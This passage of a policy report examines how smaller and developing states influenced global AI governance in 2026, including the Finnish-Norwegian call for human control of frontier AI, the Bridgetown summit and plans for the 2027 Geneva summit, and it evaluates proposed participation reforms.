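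Twenty countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the number of leaders as 22, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Finland's two signatures may also explain why *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21 a day later, although another country could have joined by then.

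Smaller states wrote the call, but its supporters included Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain. Eleven of the first 20 countries to sign were European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no country from Latin America, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands signed at the launch. South Africa and Türkiye signed although neither had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier, so their absence from that list probably did not mean they lacked interest in AI governance.

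The call had the support of 26 countries by 25 September, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and of 32 countries and the Commission by 20 November, according to Global Issues. Six countries joined in the first four days, and only six more in the following eight weeks. Those 32 countries are about a sixth of the UN's members and roughly a third of the number that endorsed the much milder New Delhi text.

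The United States and China did not sign at the launch, and Stanciuc found that the UK, France, Japan and India were missing too. Some of these governments may have wanted to lead their own effort. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he hoped to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's presidency of the G20, and President Macron hosted the Paris Call in November. The American objection is more basic. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risks as a "hoax".

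### What other governments said in New York

The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said 135 leaders raised concerns about AI that week.

Many developing countries asked first for a part in writing the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI would affect every state and so needed rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, similarly said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had played too little part in creating. She was speaking on 23 September at the Security Council's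 first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The Bahamas wanted to take part even earlier, when organisations are still designing their AI projects. Sebastian Bastian, its innovation minister, told a UN panel on disasters that whether a technology exists matters less to small states than whether they can get it, adapt it to local conditions, and "rely on it when our people need it most", according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026). The Bahamas is exposed to hurricanes, so Bastian asked for better access to forecasting, satellite images and early-warning systems, and for the skills to maintain them. He also wanted Caribbean countries to pool their experts but each keep control of critical decisions. He was the only government representative on the panel, which included Google DeepMind.

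Bastian said the Bahamas was building on relationships it had formed at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. This is limited evidence that the meeting was useful to a country of its size, even though it produced no agreement.

Pakistan was more wary of safety rules. Some researchers and company executives were calling for slower frontier AI development, though Perspektif reported that the companies disagreed on this. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his government took these calls seriously, but that slowing development "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If governments limited the training of larger models, the companies and countries that already had such models could keep their lead, and everyone else would have to buy from them. Pakistan has long had a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear-weapon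 states and which Pakistan never joined.

Türkiye's foreign minister signed the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call, and the next day President Erdoğan asked for more. He said a common legal framework was "long overdue" and urged governments to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Unlike the call, a convention would legally bind the states that ratified it. But it could take years to negotiate, and would do little about frontier models if the countries where companies build them refused to ratify it.

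Other governments rejected the emphasis on risk. Kashim Shettima, Nigeria's vice president, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively and offered limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. Neither Nigeria nor Argentina is among the main AI powers, so inviting more countries would also bring in governments that oppose stricter rules.

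### Who came to Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The UN had expected about 150 participants, in person and online. More than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). These figures count people, so they can't be compared with the number of countries at the earlier summits.

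Global Issues listed the expected guests three days beforehand. They included ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts, AI industry leaders and the heads of AI safety institutes. Members of the Scientific Panel were also due to attend. Barbados had arranged to host the Panel's second in-person meeting that month, so many of the scientists it wanted to hear from already had a reason to come. Macron and Brad Smith of Microsoft spoke by video.

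The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda. They devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries feared missing out on AI's benefits. They had planned for calls to action and pledges, but no negotiated outcome. That made it easier for the United States to attend, because its diplomat would not have to refuse a text in public. It also meant the hosts could not use the summit to make any government accept an obligation.

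### Guterres's proposed framework

António Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework at the summit. According to allAfrica (2026), it would cover common safety measures and testing methods, minimum requirements for transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply all of this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to develop it within a year, and to be more open about near misses as well as serious incidents. Countries can learn from each other's near misses before anyone is harmed.

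Gill had said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and not regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, and Guterres accepted that no single model would suit all of them. A ministry with two digital specialists could adopt ready-made terms and tests.

It is harder to see how independent oversight would work without regulation. An international body could evaluate a model only if the developer agreed or the developer's home government required it. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The framework's advisory parts could go ahead without American support, but oversight of American companies probably could not.

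Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to do the work. The one-year deadline falls after the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, where governments are already due to negotiate common understandings. That meeting would be an obvious place to start, although the call from Bridgetown does not oblige the co-chairs to act on it.

### The Bridgetown Call to Action

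According to Xinhua, participants used the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity to ask public, private and charitable funders to put more money into helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Guterres's proposed global fund would be one way to do this. They also wanted institutions, above all those of developing countries, to become better at handling the risks of AI.

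Their most concrete idea was for regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give each country a basic level of computing power. A university in Barbados could then, for example, test how a model handled Bajan, the local creole, without the island having to buy and maintain its own chips. Such a pool would be far too small to train a frontier model. Its members would also have to agree on who went first when several needed it at once, and they would still depend on a few foreign companies for the chips.

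Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, almost certainly the one Finland and Norway had called for. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded their call. The Finnish ministry's account of the main message also included a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. Each side therefore gave some support to the other's main concern, but without a negotiated text they did not have to decide what to do when the two conflicted.

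### Mottley's demands

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated. According to 谭, she said a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

In answer to questions, Mottley said that a company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank and that her government should have a "kill switch" for the company's models. These were her two most specific demands, but press accounts of the Call to Action mention neither, so both are best treated as the position of one prime minister. She did not explain which court would hear a claim or how the bank would prove that the company was at fault.

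She also warned that "the horse has already bolted" and put some of the responsibility on governments, saying that only those willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power.

Industry was more receptive to the demand for access. Smith acknowledged that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but said that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services, so it has a commercial reason to want faster spread, but not to want liability for what an agent does in Barbados. Access is therefore the request from smaller states in Bridgetown that companies are most likely to support, though they may prefer to provide it by giving customers access to their own products.

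### Which demands are new?

Much of this had appeared in some form before. The Bletchley declaration, published by the UK government, gave developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be transparent about their plans. The main difference in 2026 is that smaller states asked for requirements, institutions and remedies, while the summits had mostly relied on encouragement.

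| Demand | Who made it | Closest earlier summit text | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Finland, Norway and the other signatories | Bletchley: developers have a strong responsibility for safety | Testing becomes a requirement, though the signatories promised no law |
| Shared reports of serious incidents | The same signatories, and Guterres | Bletchley: encouragement to be open about plans for managing risk | Reports about what went wrong, as well as about plans |
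| An institution that convenes governments when a model crosses a threshold | The same signatories | Seoul: ministers plan to propose thresholds for severe risks | A standing body that would act on the thresholds |
| Regional computing pools | Participants in Bridgetown | New Delhi: wider access to affordable computing | A specific way to provide it |
| Payment for harm an agent does abroad | Mottley | None | The whole demand |
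| A government's right to cut off a model | Mottley | Seoul: companies promise to hold back models that are too risky | The buyer's government could stop the service, as well as the developer |

The testing and threshold proposals are close to what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, before France and India gave the summits other priorities. This counts against the view that smaller nations will push frontier safety off the agenda if they get more influence. But most of the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call were rich countries. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 had also made the subject hard for anyone to avoid, and the Paris Call shows that larger states were returning to it.

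Mottley's two demands are better evidence that the choice of host affects what people ask for. A government with leading AI developers in its country would have more reason to worry about what those developers might have to pay.

### Where smaller states disagree

The sharpest contrast is between the rich Nordic states and the developing island states. Norway and Finland started with the risks of frontier models and asked for help for other regions as part of the solution, while the Bahamas and Barbados started with their own lack of expertise and influence. A Nordic minister might see a delay in releasing a dangerous model as a success. A Caribbean minister waiting for better hurricane forecasts could reasonably ask how long the delay would last and who would decide when to end it.

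Norway plans to make frontier safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Ministers from the region also adopted a joint statement on relying too much on a few providers for critical digital services. The islands share this worry. Mottley wants to be able to stop a foreign service, and Bastian wants to be sure it will still be available after a hurricane. A small state could want both, because both problems come from somebody abroad controlling the system.

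The two groups have moved closer on the UN's role. In 2025 the five Nordic governments asked that the Global Dialogue not lead to negotiated outcomes. A year later, the leaders of all of these countries except Sweden were among the first to ask UN members to consider a new institution.

Developing countries also disagree with one another. Mottley wants AI companies to pay for damage, while Milei wants to limit their liability to attract them to Argentina. If a company could run its agents from Argentina, a court there might award a Barbadian bank much less compensation than a court elsewhere. Nigeria's objection to "paranoia" is also hard to reconcile with Kenya and South Africa signing the call. Nearly all of these governments want more access and more say, but generalizing about "what the Global South wants" doesn't help predict what they would accept on frontier AI.

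### What power do they have over companies abroad?

Finland has the most direct route, through the European Union. Eight of the first 20 countries to sign the call are EU members, and the Commission signed too. The EU can set conditions for companies that want to sell to its roughly 450 million people, and its AI Act already places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market. It can also deal directly with a larger power, as it did on 12 November when it agreed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing, defence, AI security and international governance.

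Barbados has fewer options. Without waiting for an international agreement, its government could ask for the contracts it signs for its own ministries to include a right to end access. A company might accept, since stopping a cloud service costs it little beyond the lost revenue. Extending that right to models that banks and households buy would probably require a law. Liability would cost a company more, and it could decide that such a small market was not worth the risk. Buying jointly with its Caribbean neighbours would give Barbados a somewhat stronger bargaining position.

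Some African governments hope that minerals will give them more influence. In their General Assembly speeches, ministers from the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked AI to their countries' mineral resources, and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, mentioned cobalt. Her country produces most of the world's cobalt, so it can affect prices and supplies. But most cobalt goes into batteries and alloys, so restricting supply would hurt carmakers and phone companies well before it changed how an AI developer tested its models. It might still help win investment in local processing, which South Africa's minister asked for.

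The United States and China have much more power over frontier developers than any of these countries, and they have made a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If they share warnings only with each other, the government of Barbados would not learn of a dangerous agent until one of them chose to pass on the warning or the agent reached a bank in Barbados.

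## Which reforms would give absent groups real influence?

Absent groups gain most from reforms that let them work on a text before it is finished or negotiate through an organised bloc. Many of them also need paid travel and faster visas, but these do little on their own. The AI summits have barely tried most of these reforms, so the best evidence comes from negotiations on cybersecurity, landmines and climate change.

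### Getting to the meeting

In May 2026, more than 65 people from five regions joined an online workshop with Swiss officials who were preparing the 2027 summit. Their most consistent request was for travel money and help with visas, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). In a Swiss consultation that spring, some respondents also wanted financial compensation for participants from lower-income countries (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy*, 2026). Paying for travel doesn't make up for lost staff time. If a charity with three employees sends one to Geneva for a week, it loses a third of its staff for that week.

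The Swiss Federal Council expects the main event of the 2027 Geneva summit to cost about 6 million francs (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). If each trip cost 5,000 francs, bringing two people from each of the 96 UN members that have endorsed none of the summit texts would cost 960,000 francs, or 16 per cent of that budget. A rich host could afford this but would have to plan for it early.

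Interpretation and remote access also cost money. A UN meeting in six languages needs a team of about 14 interpreters, and a Swahili speaker still has to use one of those six. Remote access is cheaper, but it gives people influence only if they can ask to speak as well as watch. Time zones matter too, since a session that starts at 10 am in Geneva in June starts at 4 am in Barbados.

Travel support gives absent groups little influence if the sponsored guest speaks at a side event while officials negotiate the text elsewhere. It can also fund the wrong person. Komaitis and Hickock (2025), in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, note that ministries of health, agriculture and education are often missing from international talks on AI, although many of AI's effects occur in their fields. A travel fund could pay for an official from one of these ministries as well as a diplomat.

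#### Sponsored delegates in the UN cyber talks

In 2020 Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK began paying for women diplomats, mostly from developing countries, to attend UN talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. The sponsors also provided training, and many of the diplomats came to several sessions. At some sessions women gave about half of the national statements, which is unusual in UN talks on security.

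The talks ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a permanent forum. One of its two working groups will deal with capacity-building, a priority for developing countries. The sponsored diplomats may have helped secure that, but their governments had been asking for it for years, so it is hard to know how much difference the programme made.

The programme depended on a few donor governments and paid only for officials. Any state could block a non-government organisation from the second round of talks, and in 2022 Russia blocked more than two dozen, which travel money would not have helped. The best lesson for AI summits is probably to pay for the same people to attend several meetings, including the preparatory ones, and to keep individual governments from vetoing guests.

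### Getting a say in the agenda and the text

After the New Delhi summit, the Centre for Communications Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, proposed procedural reforms in *From Delhi to Geneva*. They want organisers to hold regular open consultations on a published timetable and to put all written submissions online. Outside groups would help set the agenda and draft the outcomes through working groups or steering committees. Organisers would then publish summaries of how contributions had affected their decisions.

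The summaries might make the most difference, because organisers would have to give a reason for ignoring a proposal. They would mainly require staff time. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue. One person spending 20 minutes on each reply would need about three months to answer them all, or less if the replies grouped similar proposals.

Publishing drafts also makes it harder for diplomats to trade concessions, because everyone can see the first version, and it lets a company that dislikes a clause start lobbying against it sooner. But a large company may be able to get a draft anyway, while a small charity or a government without good contacts probably can't.

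NETmundial, a 2014 internet governance meeting in São Paulo, tried much of this. The organisers put a draft online and received more than a thousand comments. At the meeting, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts queued at separate microphones and took turns to speak. This open process gave civil society groups a fair hearing, but the result was non-binding, and the agreed principles left out net neutrality, which many of those groups wanted.

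A host can easily make a civil society seat on an organising committee a token one by choosing a friendly organisation, showing it the agenda after ministers have approved it, and listing its name in the programme. Hickok and colleagues wrote that the terms of civil society's inclusion in New Delhi "weren't negotiated; they were granted". A seat gives civil society groups more influence if they choose who fills it and that person sees the drafts while officials can still change them.

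#### The landmine ban

Campaigners had much more influence on the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and other groups, could speak in the negotiating sessions but had no vote.

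The governments agreed that a two-thirds majority could decide disputed points, so no single state could block the treaty. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December 1997, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 governments signed. Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped.

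The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It worked reasonably well without them for years, but its members felt less secure about giving up mines after Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026. The treaty is the best-known example of middle-sized states making rules without the largest powers, and Finland is one of the two countries that wrote the 2026 call to control frontier AI.

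The method would also be harder to use for frontier AI, because most governments that want to control it have no frontier models to give up, whereas many that banned landmines had their own mines to destroy. These governments could agree to buy only models that had passed independent tests, but they would need enough customers to make American and Chinese developers care. Twenty middle-sized economies might have enough, especially if the EU were among them.

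The mine ban treaty shows that campaigners can influence a text without a vote. The campaigners against mines had expertise about the injuries mines caused, sympathetic governments that wanted their help, and one simple demand. Civil society groups at AI summits have many demands, and those that worry about catastrophic risk often want different things from those that work on jobs or surveillance.

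### Keeping the process going between summits

Uncertainty about future hosts continued after the New Delhi summit. In February 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the United Arab Emirates would host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo (2026). But at the workshop in May, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits. A charity trying to raise money for 2028 would not have known which government to contact.

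Hickok and colleagues say the summits lack a permanent secretariat. One could keep the list of contacts, run consultations to a standard procedure and help each new host. Ten staff at 200,000 francs each would cost 2 million francs a year. A few rich governments or companies would probably supply most of the money, so the office would need to publish its accounts and include countries that paid little or nothing on its governing board.

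Participants in the May workshop also wanted a public register of summit promises. Each promise would have a named owner and a deadline, with a review between summits and some independent monitoring. One model they discussed was a traffic-light system for tracking recommendations from the UN's reviews of countries' human rights records.

The register would have been useful for the Seoul ministers' plan to propose risk thresholds. An entry marked red in February 2025 would have prompted questions to the ministers in Paris, though it would not have forced anyone to act. Governments could easily evade such a system by making promises so vague that they would always be marked green, such as a promise to "promote dialogue".

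Rotating hosts between regions would give more countries a turn at setting priorities. It would also bring the meeting closer to people who can't easily reach Europe. But few governments can pay for a large summit, so the summits could still move only between wealthy capitals. Barbados avoided part of this problem by sharing its November 2026 summit with the UN.

Rotation without a secretariat could reduce continuity, but a secretariat would add another permanent body for small governments to follow. Latin American participants in the workshop already considered the growing number of overlapping AI meetings a problem, and wanted Switzerland to link existing processes.

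### Building capacity at home

Travel funding and early access to drafts do little to help a government that has nobody who can assess what a draft would do. The main international proposal for building that expertise is the Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. In New Delhi, Guterres said its target was $3 billion, less than one per cent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).

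#### How the Global Fund would work

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which contains the Secretary-General's plan, sorts countries into five tiers of AI development, from 0 to 4. Tier 0 countries have few specialists, little computing power or data, and usually no national strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members.

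The fund would start with tier 0 countries, helping them acquire a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and international contacts. It would begin with $1 billion to $3 billion and aim to move a first group of countries to tier 1 in two to four years. The UN expects that these countries could then take part effectively in international discussions on AI. Even if governments financed the fund now, it would come too late for the 2027 summit.

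The amount is modest given how many countries might want help. The UN classes 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Dividing $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, or $8 million a year for four years. Dividing $1 billion would give each about $11 million in total. That could pay for training, a small national team and rented computing power, but not for a large data centre.

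Voluntary contributions from governments and charitable foundations would supply the core funding. The UN also suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, platforms would have to donate on $6 trillion of transactions to raise $3 billion. The UN compares the idea with the airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The countries that adopted that charge made it compulsory for passengers, so the comparison probably makes the voluntary version look more promising than it is.

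Representatives of recipients would sit on its steering committee alongside donors and UN agencies, which would give recipients some say in how the fund worked. Independent panels would assess proposals. Civil society would give its views through an advisory group. That would be a weaker position than in the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN cites as a possible model and whose board has places for charities and affected communities.

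Company donations can also create conflicts of interest, and Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* recommends that any new fund have safeguards against them. For example, a cloud provider could donate computing time to a government that then built its public services on that provider's system. This would help at first, but leave the country more dependent on the provider when the free period ended.

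The fund could also remain a proposal. The Secretary-General warned in 2025 that several promises of money for AI had been made without a clear source for the money. The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, lists the first milestone as "Completed", but that milestone only required submitting the financing report.

#### The African plan and regional institutes

Segun and colleagues made a more specific proposal for Africa in 2025. Their plan has five parts:

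- AI policy that puts the human rights of the people most vulnerable to harm first
- an African AI safety institute
- public education about AI and its risks
- an early-warning system, with safety tests in more than 25 African languages
- an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security

The institute and the language tests are the parts most likely to affect a summit. African officials could arrive with evidence that a specific model fails in Hausa, which developers would find harder to dismiss than a general request for inclusion. The annual forum could help these officials agree on a position beforehand. Public education would do more for people at home than for negotiators, although voters who understand the risks may put more pressure on their governments.

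A regional institute would cost each country much less than a national one. It could start with language tests, which are fairly cheap because researchers have already developed some and can run many on publicly available models. Testing for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities would cost more and require the developer's cooperation. An African institute could probably expect far less than the £100 million that Britain put into its taskforce.

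The institute would have little real influence if companies could refuse it access, or if governments ignored its findings when they bought AI systems. The African Union could reduce that risk by asking its members to require the institute's tests in public contracts. The emphasis on human rights may be harder to put into practice where governments want to monitor their opponents. The institute's researchers would need the freedom to publish findings that embarrass a member state.

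A Caribbean institute could work similarly for several islands at once. But regional bodies need a member government to provide a building, salaries and political support every year. An institute set up with a three-year grant can lose all its staff when the grant ends.

### Bargaining as a bloc

The Alliance of Small Island States is the best example of small countries changing an international agreement. It formed in 1990, during the first negotiations on climate change, and now has 39 members. They share negotiators, agree on common positions and draw on outside lawyers and scientists, some of them funded by European governments. Small islands also have a reserved seat on the 11-member bureau that helps run the UN climate conferences.

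At the Copenhagen conference in 2009, small island states wanted governments to limit warming to 1.5°C, because a rise of 2°C could make some of them uninhabitable. The Copenhagen Accord instead referred to 2°C, but it provided for a later review of the 1.5°C limit. The islands spent the following years building support among other developing countries, and a scientific review found that 2°C was not a safe limit. In Paris in 2015, the Marshall Islands helped to lead a coalition that included the EU and later the United States. Governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

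The islands succeeded partly because they had a single, memorable number and pressed the same demand in the same process for at least six years. A bloc would struggle to do that at the AI summits without a secretariat or a stable agenda. The UN's Global Dialogue may suit this approach better if member states extend it beyond 2027.

The islands were less successful at securing money. The decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement states that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for "any liability or compensation". The United States had insisted on this. Governments created a fund for loss and damage in 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu proposed an insurance scheme on the islands' behalf. By 2025, they had pledged less than $1 billion to the fund. Mia Mottley's demand for compensation from AI companies could meet the same resistance.

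Agreeing on the 1.5°C target also didn't guarantee that countries would meet it. 2024 was the first year in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level. Even so, the target influenced national plans and gave campaigners a standard for judging them. A comparable demand for AI might be that no developer releases a frontier model without an independent test. An alliance of small states could repeat that demand at every meeting, whoever hosted it.

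Such an alliance would be cheap compared with the Global Fund, with a few shared negotiators and technical advisers costing perhaps a few million dollars a year. But its members would have to give up some freedom to make separate deals.

### Could middle-sized countries build their own models?

Countries can also gain influence by having something the largest powers need. Several middle-sized countries could pool computing power, researchers and money to build advanced models. They would then depend less on American and Chinese companies and know more about the technology when they negotiated.

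Interest in this idea grew in 2026. Alanoca and Okolo describe how the New Delhi organisers promoted "middle powers" as an alternative source of influence, after a speech in Davos by the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the announcement of a Swiss conference on the subject, cites American export controls on frontier models and unpredictable AI costs as recent shocks. Countries that had built their public services around a foreign model had good reason to worry about both.

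Switzerland has already made a smaller attempt. In 2025 two of its federal universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Anyone can inspect or adapt it. It shows that a country without a large AI company can build something useful, particularly for languages that commercial developers neglect. But Apertus was not close to the frontier when it came out, so it gave Switzerland little power over the companies at the frontier.

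A joint programme to build frontier AI models would probably cost billions of dollars a year. The partners would also need to agree on where to put the computers, who could use the models and which country's laws applied. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is an encouraging precedent because its members have shared the costs and results of expensive research since 1954, with contributions based on national income. But CERN does not build a product that its members' companies want to sell. France might hesitate to support a joint model that competed with the French company Mistral.

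Even a successful programme would leave out most of the countries that are absent now. Its obvious partners would be countries such as Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the UK, and perhaps India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these already attend the summits. Tier 0 countries have few chips or researchers to contribute, and islands with expensive electricity are poor sites for data centres.

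The partners could admit smaller countries in exchange for language data or local testing, and guarantee them access to the finished models. But without a vote on how the models were built, those countries would be replacing one foreign supplier with another. They might prefer the new supplier, especially if the models were open and the countries could run them on their own machines.

A joint developer would also create new safety problems. It would add another organisation to the competition to build more capable systems, and if it released a dangerous open model, nobody could recall it. The partners would bring more technical knowledge to a safety negotiation, but they would also have an investment to protect, and some might resist rules they had previously asked for.

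### What Switzerland has promised for 2027

In New Delhi, the ambassador responsible for much of the preparation for Switzerland's summit said the government had not decided on its focus and would develop it with everyone, according to *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026). He also promised to help communities with fewer resources find out which AI meetings were worth attending. In July, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, listed developing countries' participation in AI among the questions Switzerland would emphasise in 2027, La Télé reported.

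On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government announced two priorities for the 2027 Geneva AI summit: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, to lead the preparations. Governments, businesses, researchers and civil society can take part in a series of "Road to Geneva" events and consultations, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

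| What critics and participants asked for | What Switzerland had announced by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dates that don't exclude people from particular regions | 21 and 22 June 2027, which avoids Lunar New Year, Ramadan and Eid al-Adha |
| Travel money and help with visas | No travel fund or special visa arrangements in the August announcements |
| A role in setting the agenda | Open consultations and preparatory events, but the government chose the two priorities |
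| An explanation of how organisers use contributions | None in the August announcements |
| Limits on company influence | A promise that sponsors will not affect the strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes |
| Continuity after the summit | A stated aim of lasting partnerships, while officials consider how to make the series more permanent |

The date is a clear improvement on New Delhi's, and Rösti announced it almost a year ahead. The promise about sponsors is also useful, but hard to verify unless the organisers publish who pays, how much, and what they get in return. A company could get a prominent speaking slot or a private dinner with ministers without any change to the official agenda.

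The consultations reached a narrower group than their recommendations suggest. In April, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace Foundation advised the government to treat people from the Global South as co-designers of the summit and to be open about how it selects participants. But their roundtable was by invitation only. The published participant list includes staff from Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business and Swiss universities, but no one from a trade union or a foreign government. The organisers also took 55 written submissions through an open online form, which broadened the exercise somewhat.

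Human rights came up first in every regional group at the May workshop, but neither August announcement mentions them. "Trustworthy" and "responsible" use could cover human rights, and the organisers still have time to make that explicit. But without a written reply, the participants cannot tell whether officials rejected their request or expected to deal with it later.

At a business event in September, Rösti said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). France and India had similar aims when they hosted. The Swiss can still involve unions and small states, but this aim gives the organisers a reason to put investors first when they allocate limited places and money.

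Switzerland has set itself a fairly high standard on participation. At the first Global Dialogue, Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries, and asked the UN to set an example by including all kinds of participants in its own work. With six months left, the Swiss organisers could still publish a draft declaration for comment, answer the main proposals in writing and cover travel for some of the people who cannot afford to come to Geneva. They would have to set up a travel fund soon, because anyone who needs a visa for June has to know by early spring who is paying for the trip.
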